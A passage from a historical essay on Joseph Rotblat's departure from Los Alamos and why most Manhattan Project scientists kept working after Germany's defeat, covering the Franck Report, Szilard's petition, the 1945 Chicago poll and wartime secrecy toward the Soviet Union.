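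Rotblat's conversations with Niels Bohr added to his unease. Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on Rotblat's special radio, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Until then Rotblat had thought only about stopping Hitler, not about what the bomb would do to the world after the war.

### Chadwick's news

By the autumn Chadwick had moved to Washington, but he still visited Los Alamos. Rotblat told Sherwin that on a visit in October 1944, Chadwick said intelligence now showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised Sherwin, because the Alsos mission did not reach Strasbourg until late November. Rotblat said he was sure of the month because the news had made him decide to leave.

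Rotblat may have been right about the date, since the British had doubted the German threat for more than a year and Chadwick had shared intelligence with him before. When the Germans were building strange structures on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium, Chadwick asked him whether the Germans could bombard London with radioactive material from reactors. Rotblat calculated that they could not make enough of it. But he had misdated his own arrival at Los Alamos by a month or more, and if he made a similar mistake here, Chadwick told him the news after the Strasbourg finding. Either way, he heard it long before most people at the laboratory were officially told.

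### The dossier and the cover story

A few days later, Rotblat told Chadwick that he wanted to leave. Chadwick was unhappy about it and expected trouble with the Americans. Rotblat answered to the British mission, so he did not need Oppenheimer's permission, but he did need clearance from Captain Peer de Silva, the laboratory's intelligence chief.

De Silva showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the dossier, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to go back to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had indeed been meeting a woman in Santa Fe. He said he was helping her through a difficult time and that Chadwick had approved the visits, but they still broke a security rule. The agents had recorded conversations with dates and places, but he could prove he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded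 the dossier was worthless.

Even so, de Silva ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola. This was at least partly true. She had been too ill to travel with him in August 1939, the war had trapped her in Poland, and he had not heard from her for years. In March 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

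His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and on Christmas Eve 1944 he sailed for Britain. He wrote that on the way he lost a box containing all his research notes and correspondence, which Chadwick had helped him put on a train from Washington to New York.

### Which fact decided him?

The Independent reported in 1995 that Rotblat decided to quit after a chance remark by an American general. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed at Los Alamos for about eight months after the dinner where the general made this remark about the Soviets. If the remark was his main reason for leaving, he took a long time to act on it.

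Rotblat's own statements mostly give a different reason. Four of them come from sources already mentioned, including the 1996 statement, which appears in a reader's comment under Wellerstein's post. The other two are a television interview, GBH's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986* (1986), and a conversation with the peace researcher Metta Spencer, published as *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*.

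| Year | Where | Groves's remark | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | *Bulletin* article | A "disagreeable shock" | Germany had abandoned its bomb project |
| 1986 | GBH television interview | Made him doubt that stopping Hitler was the aim | The bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended |
| 1989 | Interview with Sherwin | A shock he never got over | Chadwick's news about Germany |
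| 1994 | Interview with Spencer | A "terrible shock", and the first thing he mentioned | None given separately |
| 1996 | *Bulletin* article by Susan Landau | Absent from the passage in the comment | Chadwick's news about Germany |
| 1998 | National Security Archive interview | Not mentioned | Germany had abandoned its bomb project |

The interview usually dated to 1998 may be earlier. King's Collections' *Transcript of interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat, 1996* (1996) lists a transcript from March 1996, in a collection on the Cold War, that may record the same conversation.

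Rotblat said in 1985, 1989, 1996 and 1998 that the German news was decisive, and the timing fits, since he asked to leave within days of hearing it. The version in GBH's summary does not really conflict with this, because the 1985 article also says that the approaching end of the war in Europe had made his work pointless. The 1994 interview is the exception, but Spencer had asked about difficult decisions in general, and Rotblat did not say that the remark was why he left. Norris also came to think the German news was the stronger reason.

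The remark may still help explain why Rotblat left when others did not. All his colleagues knew by May 1945 that Germany was beaten, and nearly all of them stayed. But Rotblat believed the head of the project had told him that the bomb was aimed at an ally. When Sherwin asked what set him apart, Rotblat gave another reason. He said he felt more responsible than people who had been recruited, because he had started the Liverpool work on his own initiative in 1939, after months of torment about whether it was right.

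### Was he also pushed?

Rotblat said in 1985 that he had left out personal matters, and that this did not mean they were unimportant. Brown argues that one of these was Rotblat's nationality. According to Wellerstein, who heard Brown speak, Brown holds that Rotblat left the project partly because the British pushed him out.

The Quebec Agreement had restricted the British team to British subjects, and the government quickly naturalised several refugee physicists so that they could join it. Rotblat refused naturalisation because he intended to return to Poland after the war. Groves made an exception for him at Chadwick's request. The exception was awkward because Groves did not want people to take knowledge of the bomb home to other countries after the war.

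Late in 1944 the same worry caused a dispute over several French scientists whom Groves had reluctantly allowed to work on the project in Canada. They wanted to return to liberated Paris and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was by then a known Communist. Brown argues that it suited Chadwick to calm the Americans by removing everyone who was not British, including Rotblat, from the British team.

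The French dispute probably didn't give Rotblat the idea of leaving. Wellerstein dates the dispute to December, and by Rotblat's account he had already asked to go in the autumn. But it could have made Chadwick more willing to agree. Chadwick also had reason to want Rotblat back in Britain. Brown's *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) quotes him on the "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics if Rotblat returned to Liverpool, where he would have more experience with cyclotrons than anyone else in the country.

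So Rotblat could have wanted to leave for reasons of conscience while Chadwick let him go for diplomatic and staffing reasons. Rotblat remembered Chadwick as reluctant, which counts against a strong version of Brown's argument, but we have only Rotblat's word for this. Brown calls the real circumstances "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, "but no less noble".

Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict other parts of his account. One example is the lost box, which some people suspected de Silva of taking. An archive in Cambridge now holds many of Rotblat's personal papers from Los Alamos, which is hard to reconcile with his having lost all of them. This does not show that he lied about why he left, but historians should be careful with details that depend on his memory alone, including what Groves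 said at dinner.

### Was he the only one?

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. GBH calls him the only scientist ever to quit the project, which cannot be right as worded, given how quickly the project's staff turned over.

The narrower claim may be true, but it is hard to check. The Army made Rotblat conceal his reason with a story about his wife, and almost nobody knew the real one for forty years. If another scientist had left for the same reason, security officers would probably have treated him the same way, and the records might show only a family problem or a transfer to other work. It is safer to call Rotblat the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds before the bombs fell on Japan.

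Others refused to take part in the wartime bomb project at all. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names two leading physicists, Max Born and Lise Meitner. Wertenstein had also told Rotblat that he would never work on such a weapon. Their objection was broader than Rotblat's, since the danger of a German bomb did not persuade them. They also never had to leave colleagues and half-finished experiments, which is probably harder than declining an invitation.

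Rotblat left because the one reason he accepted for building a bomb no longer applied. His wider opposition to nuclear weapons grew mostly after Hiroshima. He was not a pacifist, and in 1985 he admitted that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation. He also stayed in nuclear physics after he left. Back in Liverpool he was to gather the nuclear data that British scientists brought home from America, and Brown notes that for several years after the war he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

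### What leaving cost

Leaving did little immediate harm to Rotblat's career. He took charge of the depleted physics department at Liverpool, and Chadwick found it in much better shape than he had expected when he came back from the United States. The two then planned a large new accelerator.

Rotblat's career suffered more later, when he gave up nuclear physics for medicine. He wanted to choose for himself how people would use his work, and in 1949 he applied for the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. Rotblat told Brown that Chadwick tried to keep him by saying he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, but would never get in if he took the job. "He was right," Rotblat said. The Society eventually elected him in 1995, when he was 86, after Rudolf Peierls took up his case.

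Rotblat later said that one reason other scientists stayed was fear for their careers. His own experience suggests that this fear may have been exaggerated, at least for someone with a post to return to. But the spy dossier was a serious danger. Rotblat had Chadwick to speak for him, and the agents had carelessly invented meetings that he could disprove. A scientist without such a patron, or with a political past, could not have counted on getting away so easily.

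### Leaving in silence

Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, because Los Alamos could manage without one experimenter on gamma rays. He could have had an effect only by persuading other people, and de Silva's order prevented that.

Rotblat belonged to the coordinating council, where the laboratory's section heads met every other week, and he went to evening discussions where 20 or 25 people talked about politics, including what to do with Germany after the war. If he had been open about why he was resigning, these people would have learned that Germany had no bomb project and that one of their colleagues thought this was a reason to stop. Instead they believed that he was going home because of his wife, so anyone who privately shared his doubts had no way of knowing that he had them too.

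Rotblat might not have achieved much by speaking out. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, everyone at Los Alamos knew the original danger was over, yet there was no wave of resignations. But by then the laboratory was racing to be ready for the first test. His colleagues might have been more willing to listen in December 1944, when implosion was still uncertain.

Officials in Washington seem to have noticed nothing. On 27 March 1945 Groves recorded a talk in which the under secretary of war asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves answered that he had heard no rumours of it, according to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*. They agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Rotblat had left three months earlier, but Groves may not have known his real reason, or may not have thought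 that one Polish physicist's departure counted.

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were able to make their views heard because they stayed. The Army ordered the younger ones to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway. Byers describes how they debated the bomb's future with senior colleagues such as James Franck and Leo Szilard. Their Franck Report did not change the government's plans, but Stimson's advisers had to answer it.

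Rotblat could have told his story publicly after the war, but he told Sherwin that for a long time he did not want to. He did discuss it privately with former colleagues. He wrote the article for the *Bulletin* only because John Holdren, a member of its board, made it a condition of doing something Rotblat wanted.

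## Why did almost all the other scientists stay?

Several of the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos later said that they had never thought of leaving. They were working to a deadline on a problem they had not yet solved, and Germany's surrender changed neither. Others believed that the bomb would end the war with Japan, or that the world had to see it before governments could agree on a lasting peace. Organised protest came mainly from Chicago, where scientists had already finished most of their work. The protesters objected to how the government meant to use the bomb, but seldom to finishing it.

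### Rotblat's four explanations

Although Rotblat did not expect Groves to close the project when Germany was beaten, he was puzzled that so many scientists had joined because of Germany and then stayed. In his 1985 article he offered four explanations. He said the one he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority. He wrote that the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

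He based this on conversations he had before he asked to leave and on others much later, because the Army had forbidden him to discuss the subject in between. He was in Liverpool when Germany surrendered, so he did not see how his colleagues reacted.

### Curiosity

Oppenheimer said much the same about curiosity in a farewell speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, less than three months after Japan surrendered. Word and Silence's *week of the bomb wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations about the bomb, includes his admission that "a sense of adventure" had been one motive. He also called the work "an organic necessity" and told his audience that a scientist cannot stop such a thing. In *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, he treated the bomb as inevitable and did not apologize for it.

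Oppenheimer's best-known remark on the subject comes from the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. Explaining why he had dropped his objections to the hydrogen bomb, he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He added that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

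The scientists had plenty to be curious about. Nobody knew how well implosion would work. Oppenheimer recalled, in an interview for a magazine article in February 1960, published as the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that Bethe had estimated the force of the test at about 5,000 tons of TNT, and that this had seemed optimistic. The actual figure was about 20,000 tons.

But this kind of curiosity explains why people stayed until the Trinity test on 16 July better than it explains why they stayed for the next three weeks. The test answered the main scientific question, and Los Alamos went straight on to prepare the Nagasaki bomb, whose plutonium core did not yet exist. Oppenheimer did not mention any scientists who left once the test had satisfied their curiosity.

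### The war with Japan

The second explanation has better evidence from the time. On 16 June 1945, before anyone had criticised them for Hiroshima, the members of the Interim Committee's scientific panel wrote that they recognised an obligation to help save American lives in the war with Japan.

George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of explosives at Los Alamos, remembered feeling the same way. In late 1944 or early 1945, Edward Teller asked him to assign some of his staff to the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Kistiakowsky refused because he was "only interested in ending the war quickest", he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight*. Germany was still fighting when Teller asked, so he may have been thinking of Germany or Japan. But unlike Rotblat's reason, his would still have applied after Germany surrendered.

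In 1960 Oppenheimer said that he and his colleagues had been "prisoners of the view" that Japan would not surrender without an invasion. They expected something like the fighting on Okinawa, but on a hundred times the scale. In 1945 he did not know that Japan had tried to negotiate through the Soviet Union, or that its cabinet was divided. He said that if he had known, he would at least have wanted a much more explicit warning, and he thought he would have tried for a negotiated peace without using the bomb. He was speaking fifteen years later, so this is weak evidence of what he would have done, but it suggests that his support for using the bomb depended on what officials told him about Japan, which he had no means of checking.

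Some scientists did not feel strongly about Japan. Robert Wilson, who headed the experimental physics division, later said he had thought they were fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist whom Fascist race laws had driven into exile, reacted to Hitler's death by saying, "We have been too late." The war with Japan could justify staying for men like these, though they had not joined because of it.

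### Careers and trouble with the Army

It is hard to find a scientist who admitted staying for their career. Rotblat may still have been right, because few people would want to admit this in public, and he may have heard it in private.

The scientists had some reason to worry. On 31 May 1945 the Interim Committee discussed what the minutes called "undesirable scientists", people whom Groves considered indiscreet or disloyal. It agreed to keep them until the bomb had been used, or at least tested, and then remove them from the programme. Burr notes that Groves had Leo Szilard under surveillance in Chicago. Brotherhood of the Bomb reports that within hours of the Trinity test, Groves told his secretary to pass on an order for "particular vigilance" over Szilard.

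At Los Alamos, people who raised awkward questions expected trouble with Army security more than damage to their careers in physics. When Wilson posted notices for a meeting about the bomb's consequences, Oppenheimer warned him that the intelligence officers would object. Wilson held the meeting anyway and remained head of his division. Talking about the bomb was evidently less dangerous than some people feared, at least for a senior scientist the laboratory needed.

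### Leaving it to others

Rotblat's fourth explanation, that most scientists left the decision to others, covers both those who had no view about how the government should use the bomb and those who had a view but thought it was not their place to act on it.

Teller belonged to the second group. In early July 1945 Szilard asked him to circulate a petition at Los Alamos. Teller refused, writing that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He thought the accident that scientists had worked out "this dreadful thing" did not entitle them to a voice in its use. He later blamed Oppenheimer for talking him out of signing, but in the letter he defended the position as his own.

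Oppenheimer said in 1960 that it "never was our decision, anyway", and that he had thought he was dealing with a government that knew what it was up to. This understated his role, since he had spent part of the spring of 1945 advising the government on targets. In June 1945, after recommending military use, the scientific panel similarly said that its members had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

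Rotblat had no count to support his claim that most scientists lacked scruples. The nearest thing to one is a poll taken in Chicago in July 1945. Most of the scientists polled had an opinion on how the bomb should be used, and only 15 per cent chose to leave its use entirely to military judgement.

### The people who never asked

Much of what the scientists themselves said fits none of Rotblat's explanations well. They said the question of whether to stay had not come up, so they had not weighed the reasons for staying.

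Richard Feynman, a young American physicist who led a group of human calculators at Los Alamos, explained in a BBC film broadcast in 1981 that he had joined because Germany might build the bomb. He thought he had done wrong by forgetting that reason. When Germany was defeated, it did not cross his mind that he ought to reconsider. Byers reports that Feynman, in a BBC interview shortly before his death in 1988, said rather ruefully that in the race against time he had forgotten why he joined.

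Bethe gave a similar answer much earlier, in testimony at the 1954 hearing. He said he was unhappy to admit that he had paid little attention to the moral questions during the war. He and his colleagues had a hard job to do and wanted to get it done. They began to think about what the bomb meant only when it fell on Japan, or perhaps a little before. In another recollection, he said he had never seen another wartime group with quite the same feeling that this was "the great time of their lives", and he gave Oppenheimer most of the credit. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born theorist who worked under Bethe, later said that the thought of quitting "did not even cross my mind".

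In a 1970 article for the 25th anniversary of the Trinity test, Wilson wondered why Germany's defeat had not caused him to re-examine his work on the bomb. He wrote that the thought had never occurred to him and that, as far as he knew, none of his friends had raised it. He regretted not leaving. About ten years later, in Jon Else's documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said they had acted like automatons, "as though we had been programmed". Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* also quotes him as saying that "Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day", the day of victory in Europe.

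These men were recalling their state of mind from nine to more than thirty years earlier. They may also have found it easier to admit that they had not thought about the question than to admit to a choice they no longer wanted to defend. Still, they had nothing to gain by telling the story this way, and Bethe testified early enough to show that it did not begin as regret in old age.

Wilson also did not know that anyone had left, even though CERN Courier reports that Rotblat had worked in Wilson's own cyclotron group. The cover story about Rotblat's wife worked so well that 25 years later Wilson wondered why not one scientist among hundreds had resigned.

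### Wilson's meeting

Wilson's memory of 1945 was not consistent. In 1970 he said his friends had never raised the question of why they were continuing. But in an interview on 23 April 1982 (the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*), he described a meeting in the cyclotron building on "The Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the laboratory's name for the bomb. About twenty people came, including Weisskopf, and they had "a pretty intense discussion" of why they were continuing when the war in Europe was won or nearly won.

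The two accounts may be compatible. Wilson remembered that the building was very cold and dated the meeting to between January and April 1945. If he was right, the group met before Germany surrendered. In 1970 he was writing about the moment of surrender, and by then the group would already have discussed the question and found an answer, which may be why nobody raised it again. They would also have been discussing, in the building where Rotblat had worked, the question that had made him leave a few weeks or months earlier, though none of his old colleagues seems to have known that this was why he had left.

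Oppenheimer had advised against the meeting, but he came and, by Wilson's account, dominated it. He pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. He argued that if they did so without knowing that an atomic bomb was possible, they would be designing a peace for a world that no longer existed. The scientists already distrusted the intelligence officers at the laboratory, and they suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. They were also sure that if the United States could build one, so could anybody else. They therefore agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, if only so that the peace would take account of it.

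Wilson credited the point about San Francisco to Oppenheimer, though writers sometimes attribute this argument to Niels Bohr as well. Wilson did call Bohr "almost the conscience of the project" and said that he had made people at the laboratory think about the world after the war. But in 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider approaching the Soviet Union before the bomb existed, and Oppenheimer recalled in 1960 that Bohr had thought it very important to talk to the Russians early without going into technical details. The premise that the bomb would change relations between countries came from Bohr, but he did not conclude that someone had to set one off first.

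### Did the argument hold?

Oppenheimer's argument failed because, even if everything went well, the bomb could not be ready to show to the delegates at the San Francisco conference. The conference opened on 25 April 1945, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June. Since August 1944, the Army had expected the first uranium bomb around 1 August 1945, and Oppenheimer knew this better than anyone else in the room. The Trinity test took place twenty days after the signing. In his interview, Wilson called the argument a "rationalization", which seems fair.

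A looser version of the argument is more defensible. Any agreement to control atomic energy would have to come after the Charter, and governments might take the danger more seriously once they had seen an explosion. The scientists were also right to worry about secrecy, but they blamed the wrong people. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed on the policy at Hyde Park, and no security officer at Los Alamos could have changed it.

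An obvious alternative was to tell other governments about the bomb instead of showing it to them, but they could have dismissed an unfinished weapon as a bluff or a fantasy. Oppenheimer explained in 1960 why he had wanted a clear result. If the test failed because no such bomb was possible, he said, that would be very good news. If it failed because a detonator was badly timed or an explosive charge was badly cast, the government would draw false conclusions about what other countries could do. This argument is better than the one about San Francisco, and it supports finishing one bomb and testing it properly in a desert.

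The argument for finishing the bomb does not support dropping it on a city. Wilson thought the meeting had agreed on a demonstration, and he felt betrayed when the government used the bomb on Japan without "some peaceful demonstration" first. By then, Oppenheimer believed that only an attack on real buildings would impress anyone. The two men could agree to finish the bomb because they had not settled what demonstrating it would involve.

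The argument also did not depend on who the enemy was. The MAUD Committee had reasoned in 1941 that no country would want to be without such a weapon after the war. At Los Alamos, the people who most feared an arms race now had their own reason to continue, and Germany's defeat did not weaken it.

### The hardest months at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer told his 1954 hearing, in testimony published in the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, that he did not think the laboratory had ever worked harder to speed things up than between Germany's surrender and the bomb's use in combat. IEER, a research institute critical of nuclear weapons, dates the acceleration to December 1944, after Alsos had reported. On both accounts, Los Alamos got busier even though the project as a whole was shrinking.

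Most of the work went into the implosion bomb. The laboratory had begun to concentrate on it only in July 1944, and many of the chemists had to change jobs because purifying plutonium had become less important. The design needed explosive lenses, charges shaped so that their separate blasts merged into one wave moving evenly inward. Oppenheimer remembered "frightful delays" in getting the moulds for them. The finished device had about thirty layers, counting inward from the surface. The initiator at its centre had to release neutrons at the moment of greatest compression, and the designers wanted the chance of failure to be less than one in 10,000.

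A few days before the test, an experiment by the physicist Edward Creutz seemed to show that the bomb would not work. Creutz had used magnets to measure the implosion of a dummy bomb. Bethe went over the experiment and found that the measurements were correct but did not show that the real bomb would fail. Oppenheimer left for the test site without knowing exactly where the mistake lay.

A scientist who spent June and July on problems like these may not have stopped to ask whether he should be there. Groves kept up the pressure. When Oppenheimer suggested a design that would use the uranium more efficiently, Groves turned it down because he thought it was "a time to be sure and to be fast". "We were always asked to do it as quickly as possible," Oppenheimer recalled.

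### Why the protest came from Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory had finished its main job by the end of 1944. It had shown how to run a reactor and extract plutonium, and the plants at Hanford were now doing both. The pace in Chicago was slower, so people had time to discuss what atomic energy would mean after the war. Byers gives this as the main reason for the difference between the laboratories.

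Other explanations are weaker. Chicago had refugees from Europe such as Szilard and James Franck, a German Nobel laureate, but so did Los Alamos, including Bethe, Teller, Weisskopf and Segrè. Los Alamos also wasn't completely cut off from the debate. Wilson travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier for technical information, and he was free to mention other conversations. He told people at each laboratory what those at the other were saying, including the idea of a demonstration, though he did not know that the Chicago scientists had sent the government a formal proposal.

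The two directors probably made some difference. Oppenheimer was so admired that he could take over a critical meeting and send everyone back to work. Compton also agreed with the government's plans, but he let his staff organise and passed on what they wrote.

Later events at Los Alamos support the idea that workload mattered most. By October 1945, Oppenheimer was saying that his scientists thought only about the bomb's social and economic implications. They were largely the same people who had been too busy in June. The comparison is imperfect, because by October the secret was out and they had seen what the bomb did to two cities.

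### The Franck Report and its answer

In early June 1945 Compton told senior staff in Chicago that the Interim Committee existed and would hear their views. He seems not to have told them that on 1 June it had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. A committee of seven under Franck, including Szilard, Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, finished its report on 11 June, ten days after the Interim Committee had given the advice they were trying to influence.

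The Franck Report treated the bomb as a question of long-term national policy rather than "military expediency". It argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly, because other countries could discover the same science. Safety would have to come from an international agreement, which would require trust. It warned that a country that used such a weapon without warning would lose support throughout the world and set off an arms race. The report recommended revealing the bomb by a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island.

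The Franck Report also argued that if an international agreement was unlikely, even an early demonstration of the bomb might be against American interests, because the arms race would begin in earnest no later than the next morning. It would be better to wait, so that other countries would start later. This was close to an argument for not using the bomb, though not for leaving it unbuilt.

Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering memo dated 12 June. He complained that it did not mention the lives the bomb might save, or the danger that, unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like. The second point closely resembled what Oppenheimer had told Wilson's meeting. Byers points out that the report had discussed both points, and suspects that Compton meant to blunt its effect. Compton also promised Stimson that the scientific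 panel, of which he was a member, would reply within days.

The panel replied on 16 June, in a text printed in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. The panel first recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, about the progress of the work before using the bomb, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. It then reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons. Others wanted to use the bomb immediately to save American lives, and thought this would also improve international prospects. The panel members were closer to the second group and could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

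Nobody had asked them whether to finish the bomb or, at first, whether to use it. Oppenheimer said in 1960 that the Interim Committee had made its recommendation before consulting the panel and "took it for granted that we would go along". It asked the panel for a written statement only when the protests arrived from Chicago. The panel's reply therefore mattered less as advice than as an answer Stimson could give the protesters.

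### Szilard's petition

Szilard had already tried to reach two presidents and had been sent to see Byrnes, who was unsympathetic. In July he turned to a petition. He did not expect it to persuade the government, but he thought it important that many scientists go on record with their "opposition on moral grounds" to using the bomb at that stage of the war. He softened his first version, dated 3 July, to win more signatures.

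The final version of the petition is dated 17 July 1945. By Burr's count, about 68 Manhattan Project scientists signed it, most of them physicists and biologists. They acknowledged that they had worked on the bomb because they feared a German attack, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved, but they did not ask him to rule out an attack.

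Szilard sent the petition through official channels, so the Army controlled how fast it travelled. Compton forwarded it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's senior officers, who passed it to Groves the next day. Groves held it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where it stayed. Truman was in Europe for the Potsdam conference and never saw it. The order to attack Japan with atomic bombs went out on 25 July, the day the petition reached Groves.

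### The July poll

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked for an opinion poll in Chicago. Farrington Daniels, who had just become director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, carried it out on 12 July, four days before the Trinity test. He asked 150 scientists which of five procedures came closest to how they would use any new weapons developed during the war with Japan. Compton and Daniels published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948.

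| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapons in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
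| Withhold military use, but hold a public experimental demonstration | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could claim a majority. The three middle rows add up to 83 per cent for a demonstration of some kind before full use, and the first three add up to 87 per cent who would accept full military use in the end. Both totals include the 69 people in the largest group, and nobody can tell what they understood by a "military demonstration in Japan". It might mean an explosion over an empty bay, an attack on an isolated naval base, or the destruction of one city followed by a pause.

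Compton's position shows how broadly the phrase could be interpreted. When he forwarded the results on 24 July, he wrote that he also preferred the most popular procedure. Five weeks earlier he had joined the rest of the panel in seeing no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and he apparently saw no conflict between the two. But someone who wanted to spare Japanese civilians could have voted for the same option. Even on the harshest reading, the scientists who chose it wanted Japan to have a new chance to surrender after the first bomb, and the three days between Hiroshima and Nagasaki left it very little time to do so.

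### Using the bomb and finishing it

Daniels's poll did not include an option to stop work. The closest option was to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war, which three people chose. The Franck Report and the petition did not oppose completing the bomb either. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that he did not think anybody had opposed making the bomb, and that there had only been "some debates about what to do with it after it was made".

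He was exaggerating slightly. Byers reports that some people in Chicago discussed giving up even a test explosion before deciding to recommend a demonstration. Brewster, the engineer who wrote to Truman in May, had wanted the work to stop. In 1960 Oppenheimer himself recalled one man who had begged on principle not to come to Los Alamos, but was in uniform and had to go. The man was Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer who succeeded Oppenheimer as director in 1945 and was still running the laboratory when Oppenheimer gave the interview.

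Most of the critics' proposals depended on a working bomb. Without one there could be no demonstration in the desert, and a warning to Japan would have carried little weight. Many critics also thought that governments would not accept international control until they had seen what the bomb could do. So the most worried scientists in Chicago had no reason to ask their colleagues at Los Alamos to slow down. Szilard dated his final petition the day after the successful test.

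## How far was the Soviet Union the reason to finish?

The arms race that the Chicago scientists feared was with the Soviet Union, then an ally. Officials expected it too. They had kept the bomb secret from Moscow since 1941, and by the end of 1944 they were discussing what the Soviets might give in return for information about it. The evidence that they expected rivalry is very strong, but there is much less evidence that this expectation kept the project going before Japan surrendered. Officials could have expected this rivalry without the Soviet Union replacing Germany as their reason to keep building. Even if they kept building partly because of the rivalry, they could still have dropped the bomb only to beat Japan. Historians have argued since 1965 about how far the rivalry decided the bomb's use.

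### Secrecy towards an ally

Bernstein argues that from the beginning Roosevelt directed the project's security at the Soviet Union as well as Germany. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt and Bush discussed control of the bomb after the war "at some length", according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The United States had not yet entered the war, and German armies were advancing on Moscow.

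In December 1942, the month he approved the production plants, Roosevelt restricted the exchange of nuclear research with Britain, partly because he wrongly believed that a treaty obliged the British to pass American secrets to the Soviets. Bernstein notes that Roosevelt imposed the restriction even at the risk of slowing the project. The risk may have seemed small, because Bush and Conant thought Britain was contributing little. Still, Roosevelt would have had little reason to take it if he had cared only about beating Germany to the bomb.

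Churchill argued for restoring the exchange partly by citing "the threat from the east". He told Bush that unless the two countries worked together, "Germany or Russia might win the race". He also assured Roosevelt that Britain would not even tell the Soviets that the research existed. Bush and Conant objected to a closer partnership, in part because they feared it would make international control impossible, but Roosevelt overruled them. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, he and Churchill promised not to give any third party information about the bomb without each other's consent. That wording also covered France and every other ally, but the correspondence before the agreement shows that they were thinking mainly of the Soviet Union.

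They had good reason to worry about secrecy. On 9 September 1943 Stimson told Roosevelt that spies were already sending vital secrets to Russia.

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate in controlling the ores of uranium and thorium, the metals they thought necessary for a bomb. The war with Germany does not easily explain the agreement, because Germany was in retreat and could not have bought ore overseas anyway. Control of the world's ore would matter mostly after the war, and the country it was most likely to hold back was the Soviet Union.

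### Bohr's appeal

Niels Bohr wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviets about the bomb before it was finished. Gosling writes that Bohr was aware the Soviets had known of the project since 1942, and was convinced they would do everything they could to catch up. If Soviet scientists could build a bomb by themselves, secrecy would embitter postwar relations without preventing a Soviet bomb. Bohr saw two possible outcomes, an arms race or some form of international control, and thought approaching Moscow early was the only way to avoid the race.

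Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old friend of Roosevelt, had learned about the project independently. In April 1944 he spent an hour and a half explaining Bohr's argument to the president. By Frankfurter's account, Roosevelt said the problem "worried him to death" and let Frankfurter send word through Bohr that the president was eager to explore safeguards. Churchill rudely rebuffed Bohr in London in May. On 26 August Bohr met Roosevelt and left believing that he had changed American policy.

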